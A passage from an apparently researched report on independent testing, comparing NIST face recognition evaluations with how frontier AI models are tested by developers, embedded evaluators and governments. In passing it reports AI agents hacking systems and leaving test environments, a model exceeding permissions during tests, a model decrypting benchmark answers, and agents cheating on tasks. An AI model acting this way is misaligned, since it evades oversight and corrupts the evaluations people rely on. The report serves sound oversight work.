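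Dillon's lawyers argue that a photo lineup cannot confirm such a match. The software picks someone because he resembles the culprit. Police then put his picture among those of people who resemble him, so he will usually look more like the culprit than anyone else. A witness who picks him is repeating the software's mistake. The lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, and say more than half involved such a lineup. They also cite an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated tasks. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but the argument about lineups doesn't depend on the facts of Dillon's case.

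In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a false face recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective's department and the Jacksonville Beach police both already had policies of treating matches only as leads.

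### The British police test their own software

Some buyers commission their own tests. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's results that their NEC algorithm performed well, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*. They still had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, test it for their own uses. Computer Weekly reported that, at the threshold NPL recommended, the software would falsely match one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces and one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000.

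The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, then commissioned a test of the Cognitec software in the Police National Database. Police run about 25,000 face searches a month against its 19 million custody photographs. The results appeared in December 2025 in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. Its gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white people and between men and women. It ran 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the mated searches, or 99.9%. With a threshold, the results were:

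| Threshold | Right person found | False alerts, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The false alert rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still returned a match. At a match threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women and the rate for white women is based on perhaps one false alert, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

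The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of these results says that at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches, but is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office has refused to disclose that threshold. In NPL's table, the software reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps between groups are large, so "limited" understates the problem.

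Police chiefs had known about the problem since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later.

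NPL's figures give a rough idea of what the forces lost. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 92% of the people in NPL's gallery and gave no false alerts. If the forces raised their threshold to 0.90 and real searches worked the same way, about 15% of searches were for people in the database, and nearly three quarters of the leads at the old threshold pointed only to the wrong people. But NPL used sharp pictures of its volunteers, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Genuine matches would score lower with security camera pictures, so some of the lost leads were probably correct. Police could check how many of them had led to the right person, but no such figures are public.

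The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before the report came out. A deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### An arrest, and a replacement

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that the Cognitec software had matched him with footage of the suspect, whom he described as about ten years younger and beardless. His barristers' chambers, Doughty Street, cite NPL's findings in *Automated facial recognition software*, a notice about his claim for damages. Thames Valley Police told him that the arrest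 "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied that it was unlawful, saying officers had made their own visual comparison.

NPL's results support part of his case. They show that when a suspect isn't in the database, a search is far more likely to return the wrong person if the suspect is Asian than if the suspect is white. They can't show why this search returned Choudhury, and they don't cover the officers' decisions, because NPL did not test human review.

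By the time of the arrest, the Home Office had already bought a replacement from Idemia, which it chose partly by testing bidders' algorithms itself, according to its *Summary* (2025) of that test. The National Physical Laboratory ran the new software on the same pictures for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, the software found everyone and gave no false alerts.

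This excellent result doesn't show that the software is perfect. NPL found that range from the scores in this same test. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for a right one was 3,981, so any threshold in between had to give a perfect result. New pictures might produce scores that overlap. By the rule of three, having no false alerts among 401 volunteers only supports a claim that the false alert rate is at most about 0.75%, if each person counts once. The national database is about 100 times larger than NPL's gallery, which gives strangers many more chances to match.

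### Virginia's 98% rule

Some governments write NIST scores into law. In 2022 Virginia became the first US state to require NIST evaluation of the face recognition that police use, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). Under the Code of Virginia, an algorithm must have achieved a true positive rate of at least 98% on one or more NIST datasets "relevant to the application". The 2022 act (LegiScan, *VA SB741*, 2022) also requires "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender, and vendors must supply new NIST evidence every year.

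Virginia's rule sets no limit on false positives, as researchers cited by Biometric Update pointed out. A 98% true positive rate means a miss rate of at most 2%, and any algorithm can reach that if the threshold is low enough. The law also gives no number for "minimal". Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* described the rule as a maximum error rate of 2% regardless of demographic group, which is much stricter than the law.

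The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) approves algorithms that reach 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's verification test or three in its search test. NIST fixes the false match rate in the verification test. But for the search test, the department uses results with a threshold of zero, so every search for someone outside the gallery returns a stranger. An algorithm can also qualify on verification alone, although police use it to search.

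The office counts datasets but doesn't say which ones resemble police pictures. Clearview's 2024 algorithm easily passed the 98% test on frontal mugshots and border pictures, but it missed more than 4% of people in side views and kiosk pictures, which are probably closer to what a security camera records. A police force that searches with camera footage could therefore buy approved software that fails the test on the pictures most like its own.

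The directive tells police to confirm with the vendor that they are running the approved algorithm, which may take some effort when they buy through a reseller. One Virginia department gets Clearview through an account with the data company LexisNexis, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*.

Virginia's rule keeps out the weakest algorithms and those that NIST has never tested. It would do more if it set a maximum miss rate at a fixed false positive identification rate (FPIR), measured on the NIST pictures most like those police use, and a maximum ratio of error rates between demographic groups.

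### Are the group differences negligible?

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that the best algorithms have "undetectable" differences between groups. It relies on NIST's 2019 study, which identified six suppliers of search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives. The association also says that a large ratio between groups can obscure how low the error rates are. In one example, the false match rate for Black women was ten times that for white men, but still only 0.1%.

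Better algorithms have smaller gaps between demographic groups, and NPL's results support this. At a setting where Idemia's algorithm gave false alerts in 2% of searches, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, and NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups. Cognitec's algorithm had a gap of about a hundredfold at a similar overall rate. But buyers benefit only if they install one of the better algorithms, and British police used Cognitec's software for years.

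The second point doesn't hold for searches. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, searching a million pictures of Black women would return about 1,000 strangers.

The association also argues that such gaps don't matter in police investigations, because the software always returns a fixed number of candidates. NPL's figures partly support this. When NPL searched equally for all groups without a threshold, Black women made up 20% of the top-ranked strangers and white men 13%. With a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 37% and 4%. The argument fails for police who use a threshold, as British police do.

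The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* makes the critics' case that accuracy is much lower and harder to measure on surveillance images than in controlled settings, where modern systems make an error about once in 1,000 uses. It also blames users' mistakes, such as poor training and bad camera placement. Dillon's case fits this view. He is white, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes, so an algorithm that treated every group alike could still have led police to him. The association's claim that no US arrest had ever followed a mistaken match is out of date.

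### Questions for a careful buyer

1. Which algorithm is inside the product, under its NIST name, and will the contract require updates?
2. Which of NIST's picture sets is most like our own, and what is the miss rate there?
3. How many searches will we run each year, and in roughly what share of them will the person be in our database?
4. At the threshold we plan to use, how many false alerts will that produce with a database of our size?
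5. What is the false alert rate for the worst-affected group at that threshold, and how many people of that group were in the test?
6. How often do our reviewers reject a wrong candidate when someone slips one into their work as a check?
7. What evidence besides the face must an officer have before making an arrest?
8. May we test the product on our own pictures before we sign, and publish what we find?
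9. Who can change the threshold later, and which regulator must they tell?

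## Who tests frontier AI models today, and on whose terms?

No government publishes a regularly updated table of test results for frontier AI models the way NIST does for face recognition algorithms. Most published results for the strongest models come from the companies that build them. Outsiders also test these models, but usually under an agreement with the developer that sets what they may see and who can remove material from their report.

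### System cards

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document with test results and known risks. The developer chooses the tests, pays for them and decides what to include. Only the developer has full access to the model.

Outsiders contribute to OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI writes that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that US and UK government institutes and several private laboratories had tested its o3 model before release. OpenAI includes their findings in the cards "where possible and relevant", and it decides what is relevant. Apollo Research, a regular tester, studies whether models deceive the people using them. Its *Scheming research* reports that Apollo compared GPT-5.6 with earlier models for strategic deception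 and sabotage, as part of the testing for the model's July 2026 card.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their safety tests on each other's models. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than one of the Claude models, meaning it behaved more as its developer intended. A company has little reason to test a rival leniently, but both companies had agreed to the tests.

Most outside testers used to get the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late:

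- A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
- The risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover.
- A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo sells evaluations and would gain from deeper access, but its first two points hold no matter who does the testing.

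### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports, mostly by judging Anthropic's evidence, much as a referee judges a scientific paper.

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed the risk that a model could automate research in some field, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

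In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* came out on October 20. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

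The terms of this review favored Anthropic. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find weak arguments in it but not facts it left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism in this case, but if Anthropic had vetoed an earlier review, the public might never have heard of it.

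Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company had to approve what METR disclosed about it. METR wrote that the report left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR staff got company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who have legal authority, METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

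Anthropic gave up its veto under these terms. It can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

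The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

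METR's main estimate of the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The scores came from Anthropic's own version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

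Outsiders can't check which is right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR wrote that for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one announced in October. The work had begun in August, which may explain the difference. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

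This access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and included a higher figure as plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement is consistent with that figure, but most readers would have pictured a smaller number.

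The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed this threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

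Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, then wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for the missing evidence. On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British office, refused to share the unredacted report even with the committee, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11.

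The researcher Ajeya Cotra had already objected to relying on verdicts of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't check a company's claim against an accepted standard, as an accountant might. She argued that until such standards exist, other researchers need to see the evidence so they can debate what it means. Anthropic answers that some of the evidence would also help its competitors and malicious actors. METR's list of what it had to leave out is a partial compromise, because readers at least learn where the gaps are.

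### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The program that followed, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, is narrower. Each of the four organizations has its own task:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert human control, and asking whether OpenAI would notice.
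- METR is studying misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a test of the systems that monitor the models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that analyzes the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

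Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each pilot's terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
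| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Costs | No payment, free use of models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No payment, OpenAI covers computing |
| What the developer can remove | Narrow categories under the October terms, any non-public information in the first assessment | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

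The ban on publishing results about internal models is the strictest of these limits. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public will learn only about released ones. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks arise from internal use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will see them. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

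Apollo's staff can talk to OpenAI employees, but mostly those OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that evaluators discover their blind spots by talking to staff. She also criticized the lack of access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees message each other. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce writes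 that its access is not "employee-like" and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027. The program is only weeks old, too early for a fair judgment, but so far it falls well short of Altman's promise.

### What governments test

Two government bodies test frontier models before release, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Both bodies are taxpayer-funded and choose their own tests, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the US institute this access. Later that year, the two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

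The British institute also reported on its website that Claude Mythos 5 did things it had no permission to do while the institute was testing the model's hacking abilities. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic promised to study the transcripts as well.

CAISI can test a model without the developer's permission if anyone can download it. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A gap that large is hard to explain away, but the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST, presented the report as proof of American dominance, so the government had an interest in the result.

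By April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* had called this system broken. In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

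In early November, The Information reported that the Trump administration would not release information about its AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased models confidential, and publishing some tests of hacking or weapons knowledge would be dangerous. But neither reason justifies withholding the rules themselves, such as what the government tests for and what result would lead it to hold back a model.

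The European Union's rules for testing models are public. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It has been able to enforce these provisions since August 2, 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

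Of the arrangements described here, only Article 92 clearly gives the tester a legal right to access. No evaluation under it is publicly known so far. In early December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks, after both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which would put such testing outside the Commission's authority.

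### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model by paying for access to it like any other customer. The security startup Gray Swan did this for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public comparison that it launched in early December. One of its measures is how often an AI agent cheats on its task, across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
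| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan chose the scenarios, and no developer could withhold a bad result. Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so a buyer learns little from the developer's name alone. The tracker covers only models that customers can buy, so it can't show how a model behaves before release or inside the company, which the embedded evaluators are trying to find out. Gray Swan also works for developers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, it published results from a test that Gray Swan had developed and run.

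### Meta's 27 variants

Public comparisons can also favor some developers, as a dispute over the website Chatbot Arena showed in 2025. Visitors type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd, as TechCrunch reported in *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025).

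Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

Luck alone would have given Meta only a small advantage, as with repeated submissions to NIST. If all 27 variants were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating near the middle of the scale would be about 6 points. The luckiest variant would gain about 13 points, equivalent to a win rate of 52% instead of 50%, which is far too little to explain the fall from 2nd to 32nd. The larger advantage comes from real differences between the variants. A developer can try 27 styles, learn which one voters like and enter that one, even if it is no better at anything else.

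Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. To measure how much the data helped, they trained a small model with and without the data. Its win rate on a set of prompts drawn from the site rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when the data were included.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the study. It said that it had published its policy on private testing a year earlier, that private testing was open to every developer, and that new votes after a release correct a lucky score. It also objected that the training experiment used an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and several coauthors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized. But LMArena did not deny that it allowed private testing, and an offer open to everyone still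 favors companies that can afford to build 27 variants.

After the Llama episode, LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had entered a customized model. LMArena changed its rules but kept private testing. It has since become a company, which raised $100 million from investors in May 2025 and has begun to sell evaluations to the developers it ranks.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

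The research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models solved under 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25%. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until after that announcement.

In January 2025, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was still preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, particularly with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's role.

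When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI had used a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used one with 290. The gap between their scores is too large to be chance, because the standard error of the difference is under 4 percentage points. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December and ran with less computing power. OpenAI's own chart had included a lower score close to Epoch AI's. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI advertised the best result from an expensive setup that customers never got. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the problems.

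Epoch AI now runs the tests itself, publishes the results, and states who has access to which problems, so readers can check for leaks. For the hardest tier, OpenAI has 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI keeps another 20 to itself. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If OpenAI had trained on the 28 problems, the model should have done better on them than on the other 20.

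## Which parts of the NIST model carry over to frontier AI, and which do not?

Some researchers who study AI audits count NIST's face tests among them. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of how people audit AI, covers 16 NIST documents, half of them from the face recognition program. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *Outsider Oversight* that this program failed to measure differences between demographic groups in its regular tests until 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades. That audit tested software that labels faces as male or female, not software that matches faces, but it made demographic differences hard to ignore. Without outside scrutiny, a government benchmark can miss a serious problem for years.

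In 2022, Raji, who also co-wrote the MIT audit that Amazon disputed, and her coauthors compared audits in other fields, from nursing homes to company accounts. Sometimes the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and decides on access, and little happens after a bad result. They conclude that such an audit "may be functionally indistinguishable" from one the company runs itself. They want a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditors, or a central fund to pay them. NIST's face tests already come close to this arrangement, since NIST designs them, Congress funds them and anyone can read the results. But Raji and her coauthors were writing about algorithms in general. Applying their argument, or NIST's rules, to today's frontier models is an inference, and few people have tried it in practice.

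### NIST's own attempt

NIST is one of those few. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which is run by the same laboratory as the face tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the program as grading models on exclusive data. NIST (2026) says AITE is meant to act as a neutral host, use data that never becomes public, and measure the state of the art. Hidden data prevent contamination, in which test questions or close variants appear in a model's training data.

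Entry is voluntary. NIST tests models in the order they arrive and scores them all on the same data with the same measures. It posts the results with the model's name and, according to the *AITE Overview*, the name of the organization that submitted it. The program's main page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, repeats the rule from NIST's face tests that a result is not an endorsement.

The main change is that outsiders can supply the data. A laboratory with an unusual dataset can give it to NIST, along with a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. NIST needs this help because the US government, which already had millions of labeled face photographs from visa offices and police, has no such collection for most of the things people ask AI to do.

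AITE began with three tasks. In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one entry, "Example Model 1", an open-source model from fall 2025.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | How likely it is that a patch of a measurement chart shows one dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
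| Human genome variant curation | Whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly, from an image and a description | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety events | Whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted sum of the two error rates | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

Example Model 1's genome score is worse than that of a program that gives the same answer every time. Such a program would make every possible error of one kind and none of the other, so its two error rates would average 0.5. The interval around the public safety score is wide for 3,000 trials, probably because one of the two error rates depends on few cases.

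The road map has four phases, ending with hundreds of tasks, but gives no dates for the phases after the first. NIST warns that results on the three current tasks may not hold for other data and tasks. AITE has carried over the NIST model by choosing AI tasks that, like face matching, ask for a fixed kind of answer that NIST can check against a label. It doesn't yet test the abilities and behavior that worry people most about frontier models.

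### Hidden questions on someone else's computers

Of all NIST's rules, secrecy has the most evidence behind it in AI. In April 2026 NIST's AI center, CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. (The center now bears the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).) By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Some of the scores show where the difference arose:

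| Test | Are the questions hidden? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No, CAISI built it from challenges on a public platform | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Yes, apart from limited exposure to third parties | 46% | 63% |

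DeepSeek's model trails most on the hidden tests, as one would expect if public questions had leaked into its training. But it trails almost as far on the hacking test, whose challenges are public, and the mathematics and science scores are too high to leave much room for a gap. Leaked questions may therefore explain only part of why the gap varies between tests, and the rest may come from some tests having harder tasks.

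CAISI could keep its questions from DeepSeek because it ran the model on cloud computers that it controlled. With a hosted model, the tester has to send the questions to the developer's computers. Amazon cited the same obstacle for staying out of NIST's face tests. Unless the developer promises not to store the questions or train on them, and lets someone check, the tester has to treat every question as used up after one test. NIST can reuse its photographs for years because vendors send their software to NIST. Visa offices also keep producing new photographs at no extra cost, whereas experts have to write good AI questions.

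One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with CAISI and released in October 2026. Its 600 questions have answers that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts curated the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the key was that no model had ever seen the data. Scale then ran about 30 frontier models on the test, which made the questions less secret unless the models' developers agreed not to keep them.

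Keeping a test secret is even harder when the model can use the internet. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. NIST tests face matchers without network access, but an AI agent without tools would be a different product from the one people use.

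### Limiting the number of attempts

NIST accepts one face algorithm per developer every four months. An equivalent rule for AI would matter more, because AI tests are much smaller. Suppose a developer submits nine versions of a model, each with a true score of 50%, to a 600-question test. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the highest of the nine scores will on average be about 3 points too high. In the face example with 100,000 mated pairs, the equivalent gain was 0.02 points. Both figures are upper estimates.

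The rule would work only on hidden tests, because a developer can run a public test as often as it likes. The tester would also have to count private variants. Chatbot Arena did not limit these when Meta tested 27 of them.

But a four-month wait would be too slow for frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, with 5.1 in between. A table that skipped versions would leave their users without results, and making developers wait for safety tests would be reckless. It would make more sense to test every released version, allow a few private attempts and publish how many each developer used. Readers can already work out roughly how many attempts a developer has made from NIST's numbering of face algorithms.

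### Publishing results by name

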